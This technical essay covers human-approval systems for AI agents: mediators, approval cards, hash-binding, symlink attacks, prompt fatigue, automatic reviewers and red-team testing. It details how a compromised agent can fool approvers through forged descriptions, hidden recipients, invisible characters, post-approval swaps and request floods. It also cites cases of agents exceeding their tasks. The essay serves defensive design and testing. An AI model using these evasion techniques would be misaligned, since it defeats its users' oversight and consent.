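No program can meet the second condition for every possible action. A compiled program from an unknown source, for example, may do things that no quick inspection will find. Weng therefore defines a weaker version that depends on the analyser, the part of the mediator that interprets actions. The mediator must show every security-relevant fact that its analyser can reliably extract, and must mark as uninspectable or high-risk any action it can't classify. The other three conditions stay the same. The goal is to prevent silent passes, which are security-relevant actions that go through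 with neither a warning nor a mark.

This version is more accurate, but labelling a request "uninspectable" leaves the decision to someone with even less information than the analyser. That person can reasonably refuse the request, or allow it in a sandbox where it can't do much harm.

### From a command to a dialog

Suppose the tax agent wants to run a command that it describes as "Sort the receipts by date". In Weng's design, the mediator handles it as follows:

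1. It intercepts the command before anything runs.
2. It removes padding and undoes any encoding it recognises, repeatedly if necessary.
3. It looks for the security-relevant facts. If the command would download a program and run it, the mediator notes this even if it can't tell what the program does.
4. If the command runs a script from the disk, the mediator reads the script too. Otherwise an agent could hide anything in a file with a harmless name.
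5. It checks where the files came from. A downloaded file stays marked as downloaded, so the agent can't fetch a program now and run it later as if it were local.
6. If it finds a danger or can't classify the command, it asks the person. The dialog shows the facts it found, with the agent's own description labelled as untrusted.
7. It records a hash of the exact command with the approval and refuses to run a command with a different hash.

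In one of Weng's examples, the agent described a command as applying editor settings, but the mediator's display showed that it would run code from a named server.

The checks on where files came from are approximate. The mediator trusts any program that a trusted tool builds on the computer, even though the tool may have included code that other people wrote.

### What the prototype caught and missed

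Weng's prototype, about 500 lines of code, includes the analyser, the display text and the check that ties approval to execution. It doesn't intercept actions in an operating system, so Weng assumed total mediation. He also assumed the trusted path, and he didn't run the prototype with a live agent. The tests measure how well a program can interpret commands, not how well the complete design would protect users.

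Weng built two of the test collections from other people's work. He made 1,330 commands from GTFOBins, a public catalogue of ways to misuse ordinary Unix programs, for example to read protected files or send data elsewhere. He took another 28,798 from tldr-pages, which has examples of normal use. He wrote two smaller sets himself.

| Test set | Flagged, so the person gets a prompt | Marked uninspectable | Passed without a prompt |
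|---|---|---|---|
| 1,330 catalogued abuses | 90.0% | 59.5% | 10.0% |
| 28,798 ordinary commands | 95.9% | 87.0% | 4.1% |
| 22 attacks that Weng wrote | All 22 | 5 | None |
| 10 harmless tasks that Weng wrote | None | None | All 10 |

The prototype identified a specific danger in 405 of the catalogued abuses, or 30%. It flagged another 792 only because it couldn't classify them. Ordinary commands got the "uninspectable" label more often than the abuses did. The two collections cover different programs, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but a taxpayer who saw this label would learn little about whether to worry.

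The remaining 133 abuses were silent passes. In 85 of them, the command wrote to a temporary folder, which the analyser didn't count as writing outside the working folder. Another 19 wrote a file inside the working folder that would do harm only when something used it later. Eight were simple operations such as creating a folder, which seem harmless by themselves. The last 21 misused features of trusted programs, such as a text editor's ability to start other commands.

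Weng's own test sets gave perfect results, but he warns against relying on them because the same person wrote both the tests and the analyser. An earlier version of the prototype also had no silent passes on his tests, but checking it against the outside catalogue showed that it missed common abuses of trusted programs.

Weng also tested three cases in which the agent swapped the action after approval. The prototype refused all three because the hashes didn't match. He describes this as a demonstration that the check works, not as an empirical finding.

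### The trust list

Every silent pass in the catalogue involved a program on the prototype's trust list, which contains the programs that may run without a prompt if the analyser finds nothing dangerous. The analyser also marked 83.4% of the ordinary commands as uninspectable only because their program wasn't on the list.

Shortening the list reduces silent passes but causes more prompts, and people stop reading prompts when there are too many. Lengthening it reduces prompts but allows more silent passes, because an attacker can misuse a trusted program. Weng argues that a mediator that only inspects commands at the boundary can adjust this balance but can't avoid the trade-off.

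Better analysis can still improve both sides somewhat. When he extended the prototype to detect more writes to sensitive places and more ways of reading passwords, silent passes fell from 15.0% to 10.0%. The 85 writes to temporary folders seem to depend more on one rule than on the choice of trusted programs. But programs use temporary folders constantly, so a stricter rule would produce many more prompts.

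If a sandbox lets the tax agent's commands read only the receipts, write only to a temporary copy and reach only the gateway, the mediator doesn't need to interpret most of those commands. A command that tries to copy login keys fails because it can't read them, so the taxpayer never has to judge it. The mediator asks only about actions that leave the sandbox, such as sending an email, which have a few known fields and are much easier to describe. An agent that installs software or manages a whole computer can't work within such narrow limits, so Weng's trade-off still applies to it.

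### Writing the card

The mediator also has to present the action so that an attacker can't hide the important part. The rules that Kodathala and colleagues follow for their approval card suit most agents:

- A compromised agent can push a harmful detail out of view with blank or invisible characters. The card replaces a long run of them with a marker that gives their number, and makes other unusual characters visible.
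- An agent can choose the name of a field so that it resembles one of the card's own labels. The card puts these names in a separate section, each with a fixed prefix.
- An agent can leave a recipient out of its description. The card lists every recipient, account, web address and file in its title, and checks each for whether the person has used it before.
- Two different actions can look identical if the card drops details. The card puts quotation marks around text and shows numbers differently, so that different actions always produce different cards.
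- A harmless program can run harmful instructions contained in the command itself. The card flags such instructions.

In one test, the agent added a hidden copy to an email. All 15 language models acting as approvers allowed the email when they read the agent's description but refused it when they read the card.

The gateway in the tax example could show this:

> **Send 1 email to 2 people**
>
> To: office@keller-accounts.example (the accountant you picked)
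>
> Hidden copy: records@filing-help.example (you have never written to this address)
>
> Attachment: 3 pages. Open to read.
>
> Text: "Here is the summary for 2025." Open to read all 9 lines.
>
> Don't send / Send

Only the content of the email on this card comes from the agent. The RateHelper dialog also included the requester's reason in a labelled line, which may be unwise for an irreversible action. For a simulated approver that always believed the agent's explanation, attacks succeeded 54% of the time when the card included it, the same as when the agent wrote the whole card. Without the explanation, the rate was 5%. For the language models, removing it made almost no difference. Nobody has tested this with people, so the safer choice is to omit the explanation or keep it behind a button.

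### Tying the answer to the action

An accurate card doesn't protect the taxpayer if the agent can change the action after the taxpayer clicks "Send". Kodathala and colleagues examined approval in ten programs for running agents. In four of the eight where they could measure it, the action could be changed between approval and execution. Their own gateway, like the one in the phone example, executes only its stored copy of the action. The agent receives a reference number, and if it sends the action again with different details, the gateway refuses.

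In simulations, attacks that replaced the action after approval, or used one approval twice, always succeeded when the approval was tied only to a session and never succeeded against the full design. A one-time code didn't prevent replacement because it wasn't tied to a specific action. Each approval should therefore cover one stored action, work once and expire if unused.

The researchers also analysed the design with a program that searches for attacks on security protocols. It confirmed that the gateway executes only what the person approved, given three assumptions: the person decides from the card and not from the agent's explanation, only the owner may register the first passkey, and the page on the phone shows the card that matches the request. When the researchers removed any one of these assumptions, the program found an attack. The analysis does not show that people read the cards.

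A browser can't always execute a stored copy, because a web page can change a form until it is sent. Irshad and colleagues' last-moment browser check ignores differences in spacing and capital letters, but a different recipient or amount stops the action and brings the card back. This is a good defence for payments, but for the tax message the check would also have to compare the text and the attachment, which aren't among the fields the researchers list.

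Their browser identifies the recipient by the name of the form field or by the format of an email address. A hostile page chooses its own field names, so it might put a bank account number in a field with an unexpected name. The card should therefore show any field it can't classify and mark it as unknown, as Weng's mediator does with commands.

### When the approved file uses other files

A hash covers only the data that went into it. Suppose the taxpayer approves a script that files the return, and the script reads the tax office's web address from a separate settings file. If the agent changes that address after the approval, the script's hash still matches, but the script sends the return to the new address.

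In *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, Hossen (2026) measured how often an approved file stays the same while a file it relies on changes. In each of 20 public software projects, he chose a file that someone might approve, such as the instructions for installing a new version, and identified the other files it relied on. Of 5,251 recorded changes, 542 affected the chosen file or at least one of the others. In 296 of those 542 (54.6%), the chosen file stayed the same, so a hash of it would not have detected the change. These were ordinary changes by developers, not attacks. Hossen selected projects in which the chosen file relied on others, so the share may be lower elsewhere.

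One solution is to approve a snapshot of all the project's files and run exactly that snapshot. This is simple and safe, but any later change, even a correction to the documentation, ends the approval. For approvals that must last longer, Hossen proposes hashing every file the run is set up to read. In his sample, about one change in ten would have required a new approval.

Choosing which files to hash is harder than calculating the hash. Hossen asked two coding agents to produce these records. They calculated the hash correctly in 61 of 62 cases, but chose up to five different sets of files for the same task. Two records for setting up cloud services left out all the files that described those services. He recommends that the mediator calculate the hash itself and take the list of files from a source it can check, such as the tool's own record of what it reads.

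For the tax agent, the mediator could make a read-only copy of everything in the sandbox when it asks for approval, then run the script from that copy. The agent can no longer change the settings, and nobody has to decide which files matter. But the taxpayer still hasn't seen the web address, so the card has to show it separately when the script tries to connect.

### Names and opened files

A file's name does not always show which file a program will open. A symbolic link is a folder entry that points to a file elsewhere, so a name that seems to belong to the receipts folder may lead to the taxpayer's login keys. The destination can also change after the mediator checks the name but before a program uses it.

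In 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz reported in Wiz's *GhostApproval* that dialogs in several AI coding assistants had named a different file from the one the assistant wrote, and that some assistants wrote it before the person had answered. Three rules prevent this:

1. Resolve the path before showing it. The mediator follows every link and displays the location of the real file. If that file lies outside the task's folder, the dialog should state this prominently.
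2. Pass the opened object and not its name. The mediator opens the file itself, without changing it, and shows the location of the file it has opened. After approval, it hands over the open file or writes to it on the agent's behalf. Nobody looks up the name again, so a changed link has no effect.
3. Act only after the answer. The agent's change stays in a temporary copy until the person agrees. A button that undoes a change afterwards is no substitute, because another program may already have used the altered file.

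The first rule isn't enough by itself. In *String processing errors*, a mailing-list discussion started by Karp (2026), Jonathan Shapiro points out that looking up a path can give different results if someone changes a folder before, during or after the search. He adds that capability systems can have this problem too. Another participant notes that Linux and FreeBSD can open a file relative to a folder that is already open and refuse any path that leads outside it. A mediator can use this to keep the agent within the receipts folder.

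Karp suggested avoiding the check. The owner of a folder keeps a table that matches each permitted name to a capability. A program that asks for "foo.txt" receives the capability for that file, but it receives nothing if it asks for a name that points outside the folder, because that name isn't in the table. Other participants doubted that this would solve the whole problem on ordinary file systems, where programs still have ambient authority.

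Holding the file open guarantees that it stays the same file, but its contents can still change. If another program can change them, the mediator needs its own copy. Before changing an existing file, the mediator should compare the current contents with what the person saw, and ask again if they differ.

### A vulnerability or the user's responsibility?

Wiz reported its findings to six companies, which disagreed about whether they had a vulnerability to fix. Amazon, Cursor and Google accepted that they had one and released fixes. Augment and the maker of Windsurf acknowledged the reports but hadn't released fixes when Wiz published its article on 8 July 2026.

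Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, replied in February that the scenario "falls outside our current threat model". Users have to confirm that they trust a folder before they start a session there, and in this scenario they had also approved the edit. On 7 July, Anthropic added that the dialog had included a warning about symbolic links since version 2.1.32, released on 5 February, nine days before Wiz submitted its report. Anthropic said the warning came from an internal security review. Wiz's table of findings lists a later version, 2.1.42, and its article doesn't explain how that fits with Anthropic's date. SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique* reports that Anthropic doesn't consider the finding a vulnerability and says it had already added protection. It also notes that Google, one of the companies that released a fix, owns Wiz.

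Anthropic's argument has some force, since a person who trusts a folder of code from a stranger has taken a risk that no dialog can remove. The code may be harmful when it runs. Wiz replies that people can't give meaningful consent if the dialog names the wrong file, though it doesn't claim to have the final answer. Another reason to treat the problem as a defect is that the program wouldn't need to ask about each edit if trusting the folder settled the matter. When it asks, the person can reasonably assume that the answer concerns the file on the screen. Trusting a project folder also doesn't obviously include permission to change files outside it.

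Weng reports that other researchers disclosed how an agent could forge its own description, and the companies they notified also considered this outside their threat models. A company can choose its threat model, but it should tell users what the dialog doesn't protect against. For a new grant flow, it is easier to resolve the path and show the real file.

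## Asking rarely enough that people still read

Suppose the taxpayer's phone shows an approval card for the tax agent's message, and the grant flow meets all five conditions. This is the ninth card of the evening, and the first eight were harmless, so the taxpayer approves it without noticing that the address is an attacker's. The mechanism worked correctly, but the taxpayer's approval provided no protection.

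People usually stop reading permission prompts because of habituation, the decline in attention to a prompt they see repeatedly. Even reasonably careful people become habituated, because reading takes time and each harmless prompt is evidence that the next one will be harmless too. They are nearly always right about that, so the habit fails only on the rare prompt that matters.

### What phones showed

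Android used to show people a list of an app's permissions before they installed it. For *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 Android users online and observed and interviewed another 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions during installation. Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions allow.

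That screen came before the person had used the app. But a system can't learn people's preferences by asking each time an app uses something private, because apps do this far too often. Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015), in *Android Permissions Remystified*, had 36 people use phones that recorded when apps used protected resources, and collected 27 million data points. At least 80% of the participants would have liked to block at least one request, and overall they wanted to block more than a third.

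### How people answer an agent

Claude Code asked by default before every file change and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of its permission prompts, while Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave 93%. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

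The high approval rate alone doesn't show that many users click without reading, though Anthropic takes it as a sign that they do. If one prompt in 3,000 is harmful, someone who reads every word should approve 99.97% of prompts. People may also reject a plan because it is poor work rather than because it is a security risk.

Planting a dangerous prompt is a better test of whether people read. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop fits habituation, although the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Even early in a session, about five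 in six approved the command, so habituation within the session explains only part of the problem.

The testers' own files were not at risk, which may have made them less careful than usual. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automatic reviewer. Still, an experiment with a known dangerous command is much stronger evidence than an approval rate.

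Many users bypass the prompts. By June 2026, nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks off. Adding a prompt just to be safe may therefore lead users to turn off the others too.

### One harmful request in 3,000

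Anthropic estimates that permission prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. Suppose an agent shows 60 prompts a day and one in 3,000 is for a harmful action. A harmful request then appears about every 50 days. If reading each prompt properly takes 20 seconds, the developer spends 20 minutes a day reading, or nearly 17 hours for each harmful request.

If we assume that one request in 3,000 is harmful, about seven harmful requests would arrive in a year. Someone who catches 13.6% of them would stop about one a year, and someone who catches 5% would stop about one every three years. Reading the requests would therefore give little protection when harm is this rare.

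The average also depends on harmful requests arriving at random, but an attacker who controls the agent can choose when to send them. In Kodathala and colleagues' simulations, floods of requests often succeeded even against the full design. The mediator should therefore limit how many requests one task can make, and pause the task after several refusals until the person has looked at it.

Reducing the number of prompts helps only if a larger share of those left concern harmful requests. If the mediator drops half the prompts at random, the person sees half as many harmful requests, and the other harmful ones go through without a prompt. Suppose instead that a sandbox and earlier grants settle 57 of the 60 daily requests, and any harmful request is still among the other three. One prompt in 150 then concerns a harmful request, and reading the prompts takes a minute a day. An analyser that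 labels most ordinary commands uninspectable, as Weng's prototype did with 87.0% of them, lowers that share.

### Many prompts or little control

Commercial agents mostly leave users to choose between frequent prompts and decisions they can't see. Michael and Roesner tested five of them in May and June 2026: the chatbots Claude and ChatGPT, the desktop agents Claude Cowork and Codex, and ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser. All except the agent mode relied on frequent prompts at least some of the time. ChatGPT's chat mode prompted users about every action that a permission setting covered, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance.

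The agent mode, at the other extreme, had no permission settings for its browser, so users could not approve or deny what it did there. Codex let users turn an automatic reviewer on or off, but only for all of a session's tools at once. A mediator can offer more control by letting users turn the reviewer on or off for each tool, and by marking every decision the reviewer makes.

Of the 21 research proposals in the survey, 12 reduce the user's work, 11 express permissions in a formal language, and 12 enforce them without relying on a language model's judgement, but none fully does all three. One likely reason is that people find it easiest to write rules in plain language, which a system usually needs a language model to translate.

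Revocation becomes more important as prompts become rarer, because each grant then covers more. The desktop agent gave users no way to withdraw access to a folder, and the only remedies Michael and Roesner could find were the operating system's own controls, if available, and uninstalling the app. *AC4A* (2026), a permission system for agents, shows that removing one permission may leave the access in place, because a person can hold overlapping permissions. A revocation screen should therefore list everyone who can read "Receipts" and remove all the grants behind that access at once.

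### Ways to ask less

Each method in the table removes some prompts from the tax example and gives something up.

| Method | When the taxpayer still has to decide | What the method gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Grants by designation | When the agent needs something the taxpayer hasn't picked | Convenience, because the taxpayer has to find the object |
| Permissions derived from the task | When an action falls outside the task's rules, if the mediator asks instead of refusing | Explicit choice, because a program interprets the task |
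| A choice between scopes | When a request goes beyond the chosen scope | A check on each action inside the scope |
| Prompts only for high-risk actions | When the agent wants to send, spend or delete | A check on small steps that may add up to harm |
| Automatic review | When the reviewer refers an action to the taxpayer | Certainty, because actions the reviewer misses run without anyone seeing them |

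Designation should come first because the person makes the choice as part of the work, without answering a separate question. The other methods are for cases that designation can't cover.

### Permissions derived from the task

*Who Grants the Agent Power?* (Cai, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that sets an agent's permissions from the person's instruction. A program translates the instruction into a description of the task, then uses prepared templates to produce the smallest set of rules the task needs. The system refuses any action that no rule allows, and the rules expire when the task ends.

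The researchers demonstrated this with an agent that registers for an app and fetches a confirmation code from the user's email. The rules let it read mail from the app's address but not send any. When hidden text in the email told the agent to forward private messages, the system stopped it from sending them, and the registration still went through.

This was a single demonstration, and the task suited the method because registering, unlike the tax task, never required sending mail. Rules derived from "prepare my return and send it to my accountant" would allow any message to the accountant, so the taxpayer still has to approve the finished message, as with a mail handle.

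Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* combines permissions for the current task with a fixed upper limit for the agent's role and a ban on certain combinations. In any such design, the mediator should derive the rules from the person's own words before the agent reads any receipts.

A system can also predict a person's answers from their earlier ones. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) finds that this can substantially reduce the number of questions, but that people are much less willing to grant permissions after an agent makes a mistake. Answers given before a mistake may therefore be a poor guide to later ones. *Let the Agent Do It?* adds that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A system that learned from approvals given out of fatigue would learn to approve everything. Michael and Roesner found two proposals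 that update their rules from the user's answers without any way to prevent or undo the update. A mediator should show each learned rule and let the person delete it.

### Choosing a scope instead of clicking "Allow"

Many agents offer only "Allow once" and "Always allow" for a tool. People who tire of choosing "Allow once" choose "Always allow", and the agent can then use the tool on anything it can reach. To offer choices in between, Li, Khabra and colleagues built ConLeash, a mediator for tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (*Options, Not Clicks*, 2026).

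ConLeash describes every tool call by where its input comes from, where its output goes, how sensitive the data is and what effects the call has. These four properties form the call's boundary. If the boundary of an earlier grant covers the call in all four respects, the call runs without a prompt. Otherwise ConLeash asks the user and offers several scopes for the new grant, such as this file or its whole folder.

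Suppose the taxpayer lets the agent read anything in "Receipts" and keep the results on the computer. The agent can then open another receipt without asking. If it tries to upload that receipt, the taxpayer gets a prompt because the destination is different. People can also set rules that no later approval overrides, such as "never send files from outside this folder to anyone else". ConLeash tracks sensitive data through steps such as compression, so it can still apply the rule to a compressed copy.

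On the researchers' own benchmark of 984 recorded tasks, ConLeash allowed 98.3% of harmless calls without a prompt and caught 99.4% of those that went beyond what the user had approved. In 50 real agent sessions, it caught 278 of 291 such calls. The design assumes that tool servers aren't malicious, so these figures don't show how it would handle one that misrepresents what it does.

Sixteen people also tried ConLeash and an ordinary version with tool-wide permissions. They gave lasting permissions 3.5 times as often when they could limit the scope, and 15 preferred ConLeash. Lasting permissions reduce the number of prompts, but a compromised agent can use each one without asking again, so they should expire with the task.

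### Asking only about high-risk actions

Another approach is to ask only about actions with serious consequences. Phalanx does something similar for a web page's tools by asking only about those it marks red. But it isn't clear that people answer better just because they get fewer questions.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the person had asked for, such as reading recent bank transactions to help with a trip budget. One group decided on every action, and another decided only on the ten that a language model referred to them. The third group began by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information,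 deleting things and reading private data.

| Who decided | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions approved when shown | Unrequested actions blocked overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person, for every action | 18.0 | 40.3% | 59.6% |
| A language model first, then the person | 10.0 | 46.1% | 53.9% |
| The person's own rules first, then the person | 10.9 | 66.8% | 39.6% |

The people who wrote rules got fewer prompts than those who decided on every action, but they also blocked fewer unrequested actions. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which only postponed the decision. When prompted, they approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that ran.

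The sessions took about 11 minutes, which left little time for habituation, so the study can't show what fewer prompts would do over months. Yan also assigned some later participants only to the group with rules, so the groups weren't fully random. But in the group with a language model, seven of the ten prompts concerned something the person hadn't asked for, and people still approved nearly half of these. For example, 84% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked it to. Some people may have wanted the extra help.

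The prompt could say "You did not ask for this" when an action falls outside the task. The "never" rules worked as intended and blocked 31 unrequested actions without a prompt. A taxpayer who would never let the agent delete a receipt should be able to set that rule once.

For the remaining high-risk actions, the mediator can choose a better moment to ask. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred to confirm at points during a task rather than only at the end. The tax agent could finish sorting the receipts, then show the totals and the questions about missing documents together. It should still ask separately for permission to send the message, so that the taxpayer doesn't approve it as one item in a list.

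### Letting a model review the actions

An automatic reviewer is a second language model that judges each action before it runs. In Claude Code, the reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. Leaving these out protects the reviewer just as removing the agent's words from an approval card protects a person. A fast check passes most actions, and the reviewer examines the rest more carefully. When it blocks an action, the agent usually tries another approach. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

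Anthropic found that the reviewer blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. At these rates, the earlier example would have about 12 unnecessary blocks in 3,000 actions and an 83% chance of blocking the harmful one. If every block became a prompt, the person would get one about every four days, and roughly one in 15 would be for a harmful action. The 17% is based on only nine missed cases, so the true rate could be quite different.

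In the experiment with paid testers, the automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers had been shown. It blocked 800 that they had approved and allowed six that they had refused. Among Claude Code sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, serious unrequested harm was also more common with manual approval (6.3%) than with automatic review (2.4%), though people may use the two modes for different work.

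Results also depend heavily on the kind of request. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) tested the reviewer on deliberately ambiguous instructions and found that 81.0% of the unsafe actions went through. The defence is to keep the sandbox and the person's own limits in force whatever the reviewer decides, and to clarify ambiguous instructions with the person before the work starts.

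A reviewer is safest when it can refuse an action or refer it to the person, but can't approve anything the grants don't cover. Michael and Roesner saw ChatGPT behave roughly like this when it refused to send an email that resembled an attack, even though they had asked it to.

### Combining the methods

*Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for comparing permission designs under the same conditions. The researchers tested six designs in three scenarios, with three programs that simulated users' answers. Input from the user could make the agent considerably safer, and help from a language model could reduce the effort of deciding. No design was best in every scenario, and they concluded that designers have to account for fatigue. One design turned a single decision into a broader rule, but Yan notes that a rule that suited one case didn't necessarily fit a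 later one. Simulated answers can reveal such problems before release, but they can't show how carefully real people read permission requests.

Since the methods fail in different ways, the tax example can combine them. The taxpayer drags in the receipts folder and picks the accountant from the address book, and both choices expire with the task. Everything the agent does with the receipts happens in the sandbox. An automatic reviewer may stop a suspicious step but can't add permissions. A routine return then needs only one approval prompt, for the finished message, which the taxpayer will probably want to read anyway.

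### Whose job is it to read?

When a user approves a harmful action, the company that made the agent can point out that the prompt was accurate. The user chose the agent, benefits from it and could have read the text. Often only the user has the information needed to decide. Brigham and colleagues give the example of an email asking the agent for the details of a family reunion, where only the user may know whether the sender is really a relative. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

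One argument for blaming the designer is that users can't control how many prompts appear, when they interrupt or what they show. If 86% of paid testers approve a clearly dangerous command, individual carelessness is a poor explanation. Michael and Roesner warn that frequent prompts make people more likely to grant too much, and they ask the industry to develop better alternatives. Anthropic now similarly argues that prompts put the burden of review on users.

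This second argument goes too far if a company uses it to remove people from decisions about their own affairs. The company also can't treat user satisfaction as proof that its replacement for those decisions works. Yan's participants reported feeling highly in control in all three groups, even though the groups blocked very different shares of the unrequested actions.

A fairer division assigns each question to whoever can answer it. A dialog can reasonably ask a taxpayer whether an address is their accountant's, but not whether a command is safe. The designer should settle technical questions with a sandbox or a fixed rule, and keep personal questions few enough that people read them. After a harmful approval, an investigator should check what the last prompt showed and how many prompts the person had answered that day, so the mediator should record both.

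## Testing a grant flow before release

A reviewer who plays the attacker before release can find many of the defects that the mediator's record would otherwise help to identify only after a harmful approval.

The reviewer has to test the running system, not just check that an approval step exists. In LatticeFlow AI's *Human approval for high risk actions*, the operator describes an agent's tools and approval steps, and a language model judges whether each high-risk action has one. This can catch an action that the designer forgot, but it would also pass an agent that asks for approval in its own chat and could answer its own question.

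### Published guidance

*SC-11 Trusted Path* reproduces a control from the security catalogue of NIST, the US standards institute. Like the Orange Book, it requires an isolated path between users and the trusted parts of a system. Users must be able to open this path to log in and to use any other security functions the organisation lists. An organisation that uses agents can add "approving an agent's request" to that list so that auditors also check the approval dialog.

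*SC-11*, the security company UpGuard's advice on this control, recommends using an ordinary program to try to intercept or imitate the trusted path. The path fails if the program can show a login prompt that looks exactly like the real one. Many desktops would fail this test, so a reviewer learns more by recording separately whether the copy looks real and whether answering it grants any permission.

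OWASP, an open community that writes security guidance, publishes the *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*. Version 1.0 is a checklist of 191 testable requirements, and a companion wiki lists suggested ways to verify each one and evidence to collect. One chapter covers the Model Context Protocol. Another covers agents and, according to LRQA's *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, includes human approval for high-impact actions. OWASP (2026) also announced an Agent Control Standard in September, and ReversingLabs mentions a 250-page OWASP guide to testing AI systems.

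Kodathala and colleagues have published code for twelve attacks on approval dialogs, and a developer could adapt it as a test suite. The attacks target what the person sees, what their device signs and what executes afterwards.

### Preparing the tests

The reviewer first replaces the language model with a test program that has exactly the same rights, sandbox and tools as the agent. A real model might refuse to attack its user, which would leave it unclear whether the system could have stopped an attack. The computer should hold invented receipts and bank statements, each with a unique, searchable phrase, and the mail account should be on a test server that records everything it receives.

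Each test also needs a version of the system with the relevant protection switched off. If the test doesn't report a failure there, it can't detect the defect. Kodathala and colleagues checked their protocol analysis in a similar way.

### Six tests in order

Total mediation comes first, because the other results mean little if the agent can go around the dialog.

1. No consequential action takes effect without passing through the mediator. The test program tries to read, change, delete and send things without asking, using every tool it has. It also leaves a process running after the task ends. The system passes if none of the unique phrases from ungranted files reaches the test program, and every change to the files or message on the server matches an entry in the mediator's log. An effect without an entry is a failure. Someone other than the designer should list the routes to try, because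 the designer's own list will lack any route the designer overlooked.

2. No program in the agent's sandbox can draw in the reserved area. This may be a strip of the screen, a separate desktop or a phone. The test program opens windows of every size, including full screen, both with and without a genuine dialog on display. A camera records the result, since screenshots may leave out protected windows. The system passes if the test program never changes the reserved area and if clicking "Allow" on a copied dialog creates no grant.

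3. The dialog, the stored grant and the actual access all belong to the same requester. The reviewer installs two test programs and has one send requests in the other's name, both directly and through the agent. After approving a request, the reviewer checks which program can open the object. If it isn't the one the dialog named, the system fails. The macOS flaw would have shown up here as Voice Memos on the screen and another program in the database.

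4. Only a person's deliberate input counts as an answer. The reviewer opens a dialog and leaves the mouse and keyboard alone while the test program tries to click, type or reply. Any approval is a failure. Next, the reviewer clicks and types steadily while dialogs appear under the pointer or partly covered. The system passes if it accepts no answer until the dialog has been fully visible for the whole waiting period. The reviewer should also check whether the agent can read a valid answer or calculate one. Someone who uses a screen reader or voice control should then try to answer genuine requests, in case the defences lock them out.

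5. Actions with different effects never produce the same card. The reviewer prepares pairs of actions that differ in one detail, such as an extra recipient or a file of the same name in another folder. The two cards must show the difference. The reviewer then keeps the action the same and changes only the agent's explanation, which must not alter anything outside the part of the card labelled as the agent's words. Identical cards and silent passes are failures.

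6. The approved action runs once, or nothing runs. After the approval, the test program changes everything it can reach, including settings and files that the action uses, and then submits the same approval again. The reviewer compares what the mail server received with what the card showed. A different message or a second copy is a failure, and so is a message sent with an expired approval.

A system can pass the fifth test and still miss harm that builds up over several steps, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* describes. The reviewer should therefore also test a few sequences of this kind, like the one that revealed the taxpayer's medical treatment to the accountant.

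The reviewer should also send a flood of requests, although no single condition covers this. Kodathala and colleagues could measure flooding in seven programs for running agents, and none limited requests within a run. They also found that some versions of one framework still let an action change after approval, even though those versions were outside the published affected range. The reviewer should therefore repeat the tests after each update, even if the developer has announced a fix.

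### What 300 clean trials show

A single forged approval fails a design, however many other trials are clean. Statistics matter when every trial is clean but the defence relies partly on timing, as a button that ignores early clicks does, because it might have passed by luck.

Suppose the defence fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

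(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is roughly 3/*n*. With 300 clean trials the bound is 1%, which supports the claim that the defence fails less than 1% of the time. With 20 clean trials it is about 14% by the exact formula and 15% by the shortcut, so a defence that fails one time in eight could still have passed all 20. A single failure in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%.

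Even an attack success rate below 1% can be too high. A compromised agent that can try 100 times, with a 1% chance of success each time, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The defence therefore also needs a limit on requests.

The trials also have to be independent. Running one script 300 times on an idle computer, with the window in the same place, is closer to one trial than to 300. The reviewer should vary the timing, screen size, number of open programs and position of the dialog.

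### An attacker who adapts

The calculation covers only the kinds of trial that the reviewer ran. Suppose the dialog accepts a false click only if the screen changes size in the same hundredth of a second that the dialog opens. Random trials might hit that moment once in 100,000 attempts, so the reviewer should expect 300 trials to come out clean. An attacker who discovers the weakness can resize the screen at that moment every time.

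Studies with people have the same limit. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested how often people notice that their agent is deceiving them, and listed the use of fixed attacks as a limitation. A real attacker could observe what a particular user trusts and adjust the deception.

Two other kinds of evidence help. The first is an argument from the design, for example that the sandbox gives the agent no right to draw outside its own window. This covers every picture the agent might draw, provided the operating system enforces the rule. The second is an attack by skilled testers who have the source code, know the defences and can change their approach after each failure. Their report should state how long they tried and what they had access to. If they find nothing, that result can't be converted into a percentage.

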